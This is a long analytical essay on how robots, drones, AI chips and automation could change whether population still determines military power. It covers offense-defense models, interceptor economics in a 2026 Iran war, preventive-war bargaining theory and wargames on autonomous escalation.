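China installed 59 percent of the world's new robots, and Chinese companies made more than half of those. China installed about nine times as many as the United States, partly because it has roughly four times as many people, but also because it installed more than twice as many robots per person. India has about as many people as China but installs a small fraction as many robots.

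Small rich countries have more robots per worker. In 2024 South Korea had 1,220 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, Germany 449, Japan 446 and China 166, according to International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figures in The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). But a war uses up machines, so a country's total capacity to build them also matters. China has about 2 million industrial robots at work, 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

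Urbanski thinks parts give China even more leverage than factories do. By his account, China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot joints, and since 2025 it has been tightening export controls on rare earths, the metals these magnets contain. Interrupted magnet shipments nearly stopped production at German car suppliers. A company can set up a drone assembly workshop within months, as hundreds in Ukraine have, but mines, refineries and magnet plants take years to build.

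Urbanski also repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if the government ordered it, about 150 times Ukraine's output. At $500 each, they would cost $500 billion, close to twice China's announced military budget. If each six-person crew launched ten drones a day, as in the earlier estimate for Ukraine, then even before allowing for rest or losses, launching a billion a year would take about 1.6 million people, most of China's 2 million active troops. Unless drones became much more autonomous, the number of people available would again limit their use long before factory capacity did.

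### Computing power

Chips may also replace manpower as a source of military power, because they limit how many AI workers a state can run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI turns capital into labor, so power will depend on how capable a state's AI is and how many chips it has. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

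Nobody knows how much military power a lead in computing provides. In *AI and International Security*, a paper the AI company OpenAI released in February, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether a state with ten times its rival's computing power would make scientific discoveries decisively faster, but they leave the question open. The answer depends largely on whether AI improves gradually as computing power grows or jumps at certain thresholds.

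Their example of a jump is planning. Suppose an enemy withdrawal looks like an opportunity, but following it leads to disaster eight decisions later. A system that reliably looks only seven decisions ahead will walk into the trap, while one that looks eight ahead will avoid it. A little more computing power could decide such a case, but a side that already saw the trap would gain nothing there from a great deal more.

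Pruet and colleagues want governments to track what they call National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. They also suggest measuring how long a government would need to redirect civilian computing to national use in an emergency. A country could have many chips and still do badly on the second measure if the chips belonged to companies that had never worked with its army.

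OpenAI sells AI that runs on these chips, so it benefits when governments treat computing as a strategic resource. This makes the paper more persuasive when it admits that AI output has not yet qualitatively changed the foundations of national power, even at the scale of the more than five million AI chips it estimates the United States has. Either the models aren't good enough or governments haven't learned how to use them.

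For some military tasks, a modest amount of computing already replaces many people. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes the Pentagon's Project Maven, which now helps choose targets as well as sort drone video. In tests, a team of 20 using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000 people who did the same work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped planners strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. At its peak, the system processed about 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word).

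A middle-sized country could supply that much computing power. Pruet and colleagues estimate that in one day America's AI chips could produce several times the text of every book ever written. If there are 130 million books of about 100,000 tokens each, producing that text just once would take 13 trillion tokens, or 650 times Maven's peak. A country with 1 percent of America's computing power could therefore run a system on the same scale as Maven. It would still need satellites and drones to supply the data, and missiles to fire at the targets. The chip that guides a small drone is simpler still.

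The evidence suggests that a state needs enough computing power to choose targets, but that ten times as much adds little. A large lead in computing would be more useful in research, weapons design and the civilian economy, where there is always more work for computers to do.

### Electricity, data and engineers

If America's five million AI chips each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they need about 7 gigawatts of electricity, nearly as much as Austria uses. State A, which has about as many people as Austria, would have to almost double its electricity supply to run that many chips. China is short of advanced chips, but it could easily power them. Urbanski reports that it added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States and about 20 in Germany. Even if the new plants, many of them solar, ran only a fifth of the time, they could power 12 times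 as many chips as America has.

Späth says that data, like computing, increasingly matters more than population or army size. A large, closely watched population produces plenty of faces and phone records, but software that looks for guns under camouflage nets needs pictures of such guns, and those come mostly from wars. Russia and Ukraine have more of this material than anyone else. China has not fought a war since 1979, but Urbanski thinks it could get Russia's recordings, because Russia depends on Chinese parts. The recordings become less useful as armies change their camouflage, jamming and tactics, so a state needs a steady supply of new ones.

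Of the resources discussed here, only the people who build these systems still come directly from the population, though not in proportion to its size. About 37 percent of the world's leading AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). China has four times as many people as the United States, so American organizations employ more than three times as many of these researchers per inhabitant. The United States gets many of its researchers from abroad, including from China, and a small rich state can do the same if it pays well and lets them in.

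Inventing AI and using it widely are separate skills. CFR cites a Microsoft study in which the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the countries with the highest share of people using generative AI in late 2025, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth. Armies may differ in the same way. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

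### Small rich states, China or the AI leaders

Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI would appeal most to rich countries with small populations or high wages, such as Australia, Canada and many European states, because it lets them substitute capital for labor. Israel and Singapore were already investing in it. Layton suggests that small wealthy countries may be able to field more combat mass than much larger poor ones. He quotes a forecast by Mick Ryan, an Australian general, that by 2030 a battlegroup of 1,200 soldiers could shrink to 250 or 300 soldiers with several thousand robots.

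Ryan's figures imply ten or more machines per soldier, far above Ukraine's range of one sixth of a machine to one machine per soldier. But the direction of the argument is right. In the example, automation cuts B's advantage over A from 14:1 to 2.6:1, which helps A more than any increase in its birth rate could.

The argument assumes that A can buy what it needs. The earlier formula for the number of units a state can field had limits for people and money, and it now needs one for supplies:

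units = the smallest of (people × machines per operator), (budget ÷ cost per unit) and (parts available ÷ parts per unit)

Most small drones have four motors. If A can obtain only 2 million motors a year, it can build 500,000 drones, even though its $40 billion would pay for many times that number. A stockpile helps for a while, but batteries age and designs go out of date within months.

Urbanski expects China to gain the most because it can make everything on the list. He argues that a war between machines will be won by whoever can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting robots by the million, and that today this is China. Chinese companies had close to 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. He admits that humanoids won't do most of the fighting, but the robots that will do it use many of the same batteries, sensors and joints.

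The case is strongest on manufacturing. Urbanski concedes that the United States leads in software for autonomous vehicles and that China's forces lack combat experience, but says the gap between American and Chinese AI models has essentially closed. Späth is more cautious, writing that openly available models, many of them Chinese, catch up with the leaders within months, and the leaders then move ahead again. China also had far fewer AI chips in 2025.

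China built its industry on its large workforce, so its example doesn't show that population has stopped mattering. It is now installing robots partly because that workforce is shrinking, and Urbanski expects it to fall by at least a quarter by 2050. If the robots make up for the lost workers, China will have used a temporary advantage in population to build a more lasting one in machines.

A more pessimistic forecast for small states is that only the countries with the most advanced AI will gain. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and international politics, applies this forecast to "middle powers", fairly rich countries that don't build the leading models themselves. He argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that trade will protect them only while AI remains mostly civilian, and that they will need leverage over their suppliers once AI becomes a matter of security. In an interview published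 by Tom Reed, he says he expects the owners of advanced AI to pull further ahead. A dominant power that wanted a weaker country's land or a military base there would then meet little resistance.

Small economic leads could widen if AI makes economies grow faster and faster. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, points out that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But suppose one economy doubles in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, and a rival follows the same path four years behind. The leader is 1.4 times as large as the rival after eight years, twice as large after 12 and almost five times as large after 15.

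Copying can erode an early lead in AI. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found two broad outcomes. In one, the technology spreads and the early lead fades. In the other, the leader's income pays for more chips and its AI learns from wider use, so even a modest lead can grow until the leader is 100 times richer. The simulations assume that AI can replace every worker and behaves reliably, so they show how a lasting lead could arise but not how likely it is.

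Pruet and colleagues describe the same two possibilities. If reaching the important thresholds takes far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them, and other countries risk becoming militarily irrelevant unless international agreements prevent it. If it takes little computing, even small groups could build dangerous weapons.

Späth thinks middle powers are in a better position than this suggests, at least for now. The United States and China are racing to build the best models, but other states need only AI that is good enough, and they can download it. No embargo can take back a model that an army already has on its own computers. That protection weakens as the model falls behind newer ones. Urbanski also notes that China is considering export controls on its open models. Späth concludes that almost no state can be fully independent,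 so governments should choose whom they depend on and bargain over the terms.

The downloadable models are a good reason to doubt that middle powers will become irrelevant soon. They are probably good enough for drones and target recognition, the kinds of AI that matter most in Ukraine. They would help less against a rival whose AI was designing new weapons faster than anyone else could copy them, and it is not yet clear whether that will happen.

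The supply of parts is the more immediate weakness, and it affects large states such as Russia as well as small ones. If A fought B, much would depend on whether China kept selling parts to both, and on whether A's allies could make up the shortfall if China stopped selling to A.

Some small countries can bargain with technology that larger ones need. The Netherlands has 18 million people and is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that middle powers could threaten to sell chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denied them its best AI, though it admits that this is far outside what governments now consider. The Dutch would find that threat hard to carry out because ASML's machines contain American parts, and the United States has already used this to restrict where ASML can sell the machines.

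## Do cheap machines favor the attacker or the defender?

Cheap machines could make a small state safer from a large neighbor or help the neighbor conquer it, depending on whether the machines are better at attacking or defending. In the last section's example, State A spends $40 billion a year on its armed forces and State B spends $105 billion, 2.6 times as much. Assuming a dollar buys the same in both states, B can conquer A if an attacker has to spend two dollars to overcome each dollar of defense, but not if it has to spend three.

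The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with protecting them. In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If state A has $40 billion of forces and state B has $105 billion, then at a ratio of 3 to 1, A is safe from B but would need $315 billion of forces to invade it. At a ratio of 1 to 3, A could defeat B, and whichever state attacked first would probably win.

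*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defenses can change as both sides' forces grow. If $3 million of attacking forces can just overcome $1 million of defenses, overcoming $2 million of defenses may take more or less than $6 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an attacker can walk around the end, but a wall along the whole border may stop the attacker completely. Cheap machines let both sides field larger forces, so they could shift the balance even if each machine were no better than the weapon it replaced.

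Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border. Germany went around it through Belgium in 1940. France had not extended the line partly because of its cost, so they think the defense would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. This is plausible, although a longer line would not have made French commanders as good at using tanks as the Germans were.

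### Covering a front

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, the front has N points where the attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its force D evenly and has D/N at each point. The attacker crowds into a few points instead. There is a limit to this, because soldiers and vehicles that are too close together block each other and make easy targets for artillery. Call the most force that can fit at one point M. The defenders fight from cover, so the attacker must also outnumber them there by some factor k, traditionally about three. The force that gets through at each point it attacks is

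M − k × D/N

or nothing if the result is negative. The attacker does this at as many points as it has the forces to fill.

Their example has ten points, each with room for one unit of force, and k is set at 2. The table shows how much gets through when the attacker's force equals the defender's and when it is four times as large.

| Defender's force | Gets through, equal attacker | Gets through, attacker four times as large |
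|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

When each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. When both sides double, the attacker can break through at two points, and more gets through in total. But the defender's line also gets thicker everywhere, while the attacker still can't fit more than one unit at any point. Once the defender has five units, it has 0.5 at every point and nothing gets through. Growth in both forces therefore helps the attacker at first but eventually helps the defender.

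The larger attacker does much better against a thin line, but five units stop it too. The defender needs N × M ÷ k units to close the front, regardless of the attacking army's size. A small state would therefore need enough forces to cover its own border, however many soldiers its neighbor had.

This result depends on the attacker trying only once. The five defending units would be destroyed stopping a first wave of ten, so an attacker with 20 units could then send the other ten through unopposed. To stop both waves, the defender would need ten units, half the attacker's total, which restores the simple two-to-one ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they have not explored this in depth. In a long war, the larger state regains its advantage unless the defender can replace its losses between attacks.

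Their other simplifications seem to matter less. The model treats every point alike and allows no reinforcements during a battle, but the pattern held when they relaxed these assumptions. Stephen Biddle and colleagues, using a much more detailed model in 1991, also found that as forces grow, the added size first helps the attacker and then the defender.

### Machines on the line

Drones let each defender cover more of the front. An infantryman can hit targets a few hundred meters away, while a drone crew five kilometers behind the front, flying drones with a range of 15 kilometers, can reach about 28 kilometers of the front. Many crews can therefore attack the same breakthrough without moving, which gives the defender the quick reinforcements that the model leaves out. The drones' cameras also show where an attacker is gathering, so surprise is harder. A small state can also replace lost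 drones faster than trained soldiers, so it is more likely to refill its line before the next attack.

The attacker's drones can also converge on one point from many kilometers away. But to take territory, the attacker still has to move people or ground robots across it, where the defender's drones can find them.

The war in Ukraine mostly supports the view that cheap machines favor the defender. Drones can spot vehicles gathering for an attack long before they reach the front, and drones, mines and artillery destroy many of them on the way. Ukraine's own offensive in the summer of 2023, led by brigades with Western tanks, advanced only about ten kilometers at its deepest point. If Fedorov's figure of 156 Russian soldiers lost per square kilometer is right, Russia would lose about 1.6 million soldiers taking another 10,000 square kilometers, which is less than 2 percent of Ukraine.

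But some Russian infiltrators still get through, and the Vivaldi offensive advanced after Ukraine apparently suppressed the Russian drones. If an attacker can clear the defender's drones from one stretch of front, it can gather its forces there again. A defender with a very thin infantry line is then in more danger than one that kept its soldiers in place.

### An invasion by sea

Taiwan would be an extreme test of whether machines can protect a small population. China has about 60 times as many people, so Taiwan can't match its army. But Chinese troops would have to cross at least 130 kilometers of water, and hundreds of soldiers aboard one ship can't spread out in small groups as they could on land. Ukraine had almost no navy left after 2022, yet it used missiles and uncrewed boats to sink Russian warships and push Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who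 commands American forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned "hellscape" to delay an invasion.

Taiwan also has few beaches that suit a large landing, often estimated at about 14, so it has fewer points to cover than a country with a long land border. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings of 1944 to show why the number of landing points matters. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so Germany spread its troops along the coast, and one of the landing beaches was already congested. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany could have defended every likely beach more comfortably. Satellites and drones would now make it harder for China to hide where its ships were heading.

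Published assessments of Taiwan's prospects are more cautious. *Swarms over the Strait*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, argued that the small drones common in Ukraine lack the range for much of the fight over the strait, and that the United States also needs longer-range, more expensive ones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies published a war game in 2023 that it had run 24 times. The defenders defeated the landing in most runs, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft and relied on American help. China won when Taiwan fought alone, so Taiwan could rely on its own drones only if they reversed that result.

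An island is especially hard to supply. In 2025, Taiwan's defense ministry planned to buy nearly 50,000 drones by the end of 2027, about as many as Ukraine now makes in three days. Ukraine receives parts by road and rail through friendly neighbors, but a Chinese blockade could cut Taiwan off, so it might have to fight with whatever it had in storage. China could also attack Taiwan's launch crews with its own drones and missiles before any ships sailed.

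### Do drones get through air defenses?

An attacker can destroy a power station without sending troops there, so a well-covered front doesn't protect it. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) found that being small, low or slow does not let drones over 600 kilograms, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2, reliably defeat a modern air defense network. For drones of this size, the finding is evidence against the view of many analysts, who expect drones to make attacks behind the front easy because they are hard to detect.

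Halving a drone's radar echo shortens the distance at which radar can detect it by only 15 percent, and removing 99 percent of the echo shortens it by 67 percent. Flying low helps more. A ground radar that can detect an aircraft more than 400 kilometers away when it flies at 10 kilometers can detect it only 80 kilometers away when it flies at 200 meters. But radars on aircraft, hills or tall masts can detect low-flying drones from farther away, and a Reaper has to come close to its target because its missiles have a range of only about 10 kilometers. Radars used to filter out slow objects so that birds and cars would not overwhelm their operators. Modern computers can track hundreds of targets at once, so operators can change the filter to detect slow drones.

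Recent wars fit these findings. In Libya in 2019, one side's Chinese-made drones flew almost freely until Turkey gave the other side surface-to-air missiles, which soon shot them down. Azerbaijan's Turkish drones did great damage to Armenia in 2020, but Armenia's air defenses were obsolete and Turkish jamming had blinded its radars. Ukraine lost eight or nine of its roughly 20 TB2 drones early in the Russian invasion.

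The study leaves out the small drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine, as well as lighter long-range ones such as Iran's Shahed-136. It also measures whether drones can penetrate defended airspace, not how much each side spends. Being easy to shoot down is a serious weakness for a Reaper, which costs tens of millions of dollars and is meant to return, but it matters much less for a one-way drone. Even if nine out of ten one-way drones are shot down, the attacker may still gain if stopping them costs the defender far more than they cost to build.

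### The price of an interceptor

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 tested whether cheap machines favor the attacker or the defender. Iran's Shahed is a simple drone with a motorcycle-type engine. It flies up to about 1,500 miles to a destination its crew programs before launch. Fortune (2026) puts its cost at $20,000 to $50,000, although Phenomenal World (2026) questions whether a reliable estimate exists.

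The United States sometimes shot these drones down with Patriot interceptors, whose newest version costs $3.9 million each, according to Small Wars Journal. Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* explains that standard procedure is to fire at least two at each target. The defender then spends $7.8 million to stop a drone worth perhaps $35,000, a ratio of more than 200 to one.

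The usual cost of intercepting a drone was probably much lower. The United Arab Emirates reported intercepting 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles by the ceasefire of 8 April, according to figures collected by the Elrom Center at Tel Aviv University. Firing two Patriots at each drone would have used about 4,500 interceptors, nearly twice the American stock before the war. That is seven years of production at the 2025 rate, when a record 620 were delivered, according to The News. Cheaper weapons must therefore have stopped most of the drones.

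The United States still fired its Patriots quickly. According to Small Wars Journal, it used between 1,060 and 1,430 of its 2,330 newest interceptors in the first 39 days. Fighting resumed in the summer, and by late July it had only 759 to 827 left, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). According to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, restoring the stock will take at least three years. This shortage is more serious than the price. A $4 million interceptor may be worth firing if it saves a power plant, but the United States has no good alternative to Patriot and a second system, THAAD, against ballistic missiles, which are much more dangerous than drones. Each interceptor it fires at a drone leaves one fewer to stop them.

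By 3 March the Emirates had destroyed 755 of the 812 Iranian drones it had detected, or 93 percent, while 57 escaped, according to ARY News' *UAE defence ministry says majority of 186 Iranian missiles intercepted* (2026). CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reports that Iranian attacks across the region caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not diminish American and allied operations. The drones let Iran hurt its neighbors cheaply but gave it no control over them.

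A high interception rate also protects less as attacks grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple formula in which the number of missiles that get through is

missiles fired × (1 − P)ⁿ

where P is the chance that one interceptor hits and n is the number of interceptors the defender fires at each missile. If P is 80 percent and n is 2, then 4 of every 100 missiles get through. If both sides have ten times as many, 40 get through. To get back to 4, the defender would need about 3.4 interceptors per missile instead of two, which means increasing its stock 17-fold while the attacker's grows tenfold.

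On the ground, the defender eventually has enough forces to cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptor missiles could do the same, because so many in the air would interfere with each other. Defensive drones might do so, since they can hover near a target and attack several enemies in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

Cheap interceptors could improve the defender's position. Ukraine uses interceptor drones that cost $1,000 to $2,500 each. Broad Horizon says they account for more than 70 percent of the Shahed drones Ukraine shoots down, though it is a weak source for such a precise claim. Even if it took five interceptors to stop one Shahed, the defender would spend $5,000 to $12,500, less than the lowest estimate of the Shahed's price. The United States has sent thousands of interceptor drones to the Middle East, but TRT World reports that it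 is unclear how many are in use.

These drones have short ranges, so a country needs crews near everything it wants to protect. That is easier along a front than across a whole country, where an attacker can choose among scattered cities, refineries and power stations. A small state has less territory to protect but also fewer people to protect it. It can build long-range drones too, so it gains some ability to hurt a larger enemy. Cheap machines therefore seem to have made it harder to take ground but easier to damage a country from far away, at least until cheap interceptors are common.

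### Why the middle may be worst

Most theories hold that war becomes more likely and states worse off as attacking gets easier. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states fare worst when neither side has much of an advantage. In their model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The attacker's chance of winning is

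m × attacker's arms ÷ (m × attacker's arms + defender's arms)

where m measures how much the balance favors attack. A war is a series of operations. Each one has a chance of 1 ÷ (m + 1) of ending in stalemate, in which case the war continues. The table works out what these formulas imply when the two sides start with equal arms.

| m | Attacker's chance of winning | Average number of operations | Attacker's gain from 10 percent more arms |
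|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (strong defense) | 9% | 11 | 0.8 points |
| 1/3 | 25% | 4 | 1.8 points |
| 1 (neither favored) | 50% | 2 | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 75% | 1.3 | 1.7 points |
| 10 (strong offense) | 91% | 1.1 | 0.8 points |

When defense is strong, a state can deter its rival with few arms, because a war would be long and the attacker would probably lose. Both states then live in peace and spend little, which is the best outcome. As attacking gets easier, each needs more arms to deter the other. Eventually neither can afford enough, and they go to war. When offense and defense are about equally strong, extra arms make the most difference to who wins, so both sides spend heavily and the war tends to be long. When offense is very strong, the result depends mostly on who attacks, so both sides spend less, the war ends quickly, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against.

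Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Japan, where rival warlords fought for more than a century behind castles that were hard to capture. In the late 1500s, Toyotomi Hideyoshi used siege cannons to take them quickly, and Japan soon became one state with a long internal peace. But in 1592 Hideyoshi invaded Korea, in a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Their model has only two states, so it leaves out what a victor might do to a third.

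It also rates outcomes by the combined payoff of both states, so the winner's gains can outweigh the destruction of the loser. A small state that expects to lose has no reason to prefer a quick war. The result also doesn't hold if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth it, which is probably true between states whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Leaders also misjudge the balance. Several of the longest and deadliest wars began because an attacker expected to win quickly, as Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980.

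The model's biggest limitation for cheap machines is that it uses one number for the whole balance between attack and defense. An army may be unable to take much ground even though its drones can reach the enemy's power stations and factories. A war between two states in this position could last as long as one where defense is strong against both kinds of attack, but with far more damage to civilians on both sides.

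## Would automated armies upset the balance of power and deterrence?

Governments avoid most wars by bargaining, and each one's bargaining power depends on how well it would probably do in a fight. When armies depended on population, rivals could follow changes in strength fairly easily. Germany's population took about fifty years to catch up with France's, and the censuses were public. An automated army can grow as fast as factories build machines and improve as fast as programmers rewrite its software, and rivals may not see the improvement at all. That could lead to wars that neither government wants, though automation also removes some old reasons for fighting.

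### Shifts too fast to bargain over

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be relatively weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), traces such wars to promises that nobody can enforce. Because war destroys lives and wealth, two states can always find some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But no higher authority can make a rising state honor the settlement once it is strong enough to demand more, so the declining state may attack while it still can. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears invasion less than the peace terms it would later have to accept.

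Suppose State A and State B from the earlier example both claim a gas field that yields $10 billion a year. If each values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, the field is worth $200 billion today. A war would destroy a fifth of that and leave the winner with $160 billion. B, with its much larger population, has a 60 percent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth $96 billion to it. A is automating its army, and both governments expect this to cut B's chance of winning to 30 percent.

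If B's chance of winning falls by one percentage point a year for 30 years, A and B can avoid war. After a year of waiting, B still has a 59 percent chance of winning, which is worth about $90 billion in today's terms. A can make up the difference by letting B have $6.3 billion of this year's gas income. B's share then shrinks a little each year and settles at $2.4 billion, and B never does better by fighting.

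If the whole fall happens within a year, B's prospects from fighting next year are worth only about $46 billion today. A would have to hand over $50 billion to make up for that, but the field yields only $10 billion this year. A could promise B a larger share later, but it would have no reason to keep a promise that left it with less than the $112 billion it could then expect from fighting. B could count on at most about $94 billion, so it does better by attacking now.

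Powell (2006) worked out the general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power during one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. In the gas field example, a one-year fall of more than about 28 points makes war certain. A fall of only 3.5 points is enough if A always takes everything it can get. For very patient states, the condition becomes

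fall in the chance of winning > d ÷ (1 − d)

where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the fall must exceed 25 points. If war destroys more than half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so there is always some settlement that both sides would have reason to keep.

Demographic change is usually much slower. Even South Korea's steep fall in young men is spread over two decades, whereas monthly missions by Ukraine's ground robots more than quadrupled between January and October 2026. In the earlier drone example, software that let each person run ten drones instead of two would erase the populous state's lead if the smaller state had already bought the drones.

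However, a very fast shift may leave B no time to act. Before attacking, B has to notice the change, believe it and assemble an army. Russia took roughly four months to gather its forces around Ukraine before invading in February 2022. If A can double its effective fleet in a few weeks, the shift will be over before B is ready, and B will have lost its reason for a preventive war.

Other shifts may be slow enough to bargain over. Fearon wrote in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production processes and thousands of organizational decisions. The most dangerous shifts probably take a year or two, which is too fast for concessions to keep up but slow enough for a rival to see them coming and attack.

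The attack also has to stop the shift in power. In these models, the winner of a war keeps its gains for good. But A could reopen a bombed drone workshop within months, and copies of its software would survive. B might have to conquer A to end its automation, and would probably lose more in the attempt than any gas field is worth.

Fearon thinks preventive fears usually make war more likely in combination with something else. German leaders in 1914 accepted a serious risk of war because they feared Russia's growing power, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon also points out that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. For A, that would mean accepting limits on its machines that B could verify.

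### Weapons that look alike

Satellite images can show tanks and missile silos, but not how good a drone's software is. If Bondar's estimate of the gain from terminal guidance is right, two drone fleets that look identical from outside could differ in lethality by a factor of 3.5 to 8. A government that judged a rival's strength only by counting its drones could be badly wrong.

Fearon explains how such mistakes cause wars. Each state knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and has reasons to exaggerate or hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The estimates differed because Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and only the Japanese knew how much a decade of training and reform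 had improved their army.

Japan would probably have settled for a compromise with Russia in 1904, and Russia might have offered one if it had known how strong the Japanese army was. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A state with excellent targeting software would face the same problem, since proving how well the software works would help an enemy counter it.

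Governments used arms control to reduce this kind of uncertainty about nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps notes that those treaties worked because missiles were large objects that inspectors could count, whereas anyone can copy or conceal code. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so similar that inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree to make military systems recognizable, for example with distinct hardware or digital watermarks.

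Miles Brundage, another contributor, is more hopeful about inspecting computing power, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centers are easy to see. He concedes that inspectors probably can't tell from the outside what a data center is doing. Inspectors would also learn little about drones by counting advanced chips, because drones use much simpler ones.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that tested how much this uncertainty matters. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional country as its nuclear-armed rival threatened and then attacked an ally. The organizers scripted all the rival's moves. They randomly divided the players into two groups and told only one group how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. Both groups otherwise received the same information.

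| Round | What the rival did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confronted the ally in a territorial dispute | Same average level of pressure in both groups. Players who knew about the AI more often chose the mildest signals (10 choices against 4). |
| 2 | Struck an airfield and a naval base | No significant difference in estimated nuclear risk |
| 3 | Launched large conventional strikes, including on Green State's early-warning radars | No significant difference in estimated nuclear risk, but a stronger conventional response from players who did not know about the AI |

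The less informed players wanted to make up for what they didn't know by using more force, which they called "escalating to de-escalate". This supports the worry about hidden software, but only for the period after fighting has begun. The findings of no difference are weaker evidence, because a game with 29 players can detect only large effects. Both groups also faced a rival that had AI, so the game can't show whether AI itself makes crises more dangerous.

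A government that can't judge its rival's software might also become more careful. Armies reveal much about their abilities when they fight. Anyone can study how Russian and Ukrainian drones perform, but this doesn't show how well software that a state is saving for a larger war would work.

### Crises at machine speed

In a crisis, leaders try to show how much they are willing to risk without starting a war. They move ships, call up reservists and watch how the other side reacts. Autonomous weapons might react before leaders understand what has happened, and a government that sends machines risks less than one that sends its own people.

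RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored this with a wargame set in a future East Asia, where China, the United States and American allies all have large numbers of autonomous systems. The analyst Fukuda, writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, recounts how it went:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI command system. This had little effect, because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the system.
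2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defenses to work fully autonomously. China only watched.
3. Following its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies began hunting its submarines, it shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
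5. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American side said it would next have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

In a RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also found a new way to show resolve, by switching their systems to more autonomous settings. RAND judged that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

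Fukuda stresses that escalation depended on how people and machines were combined. It was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, which was roughly the American and Japanese approach. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the American and Japanese approach let China choose when to escalate.

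Misunderstanding seems to explain more of this sequence than speed does. The blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell what an AI's choice was supposed to mean, and sinking an uncrewed ship may have looked low-risk to China. The allies, who mostly kept people in charge, made the decision that killed the first sailors. The game was an exploratory exercise with no comparison group, so different players might have stopped sooner.

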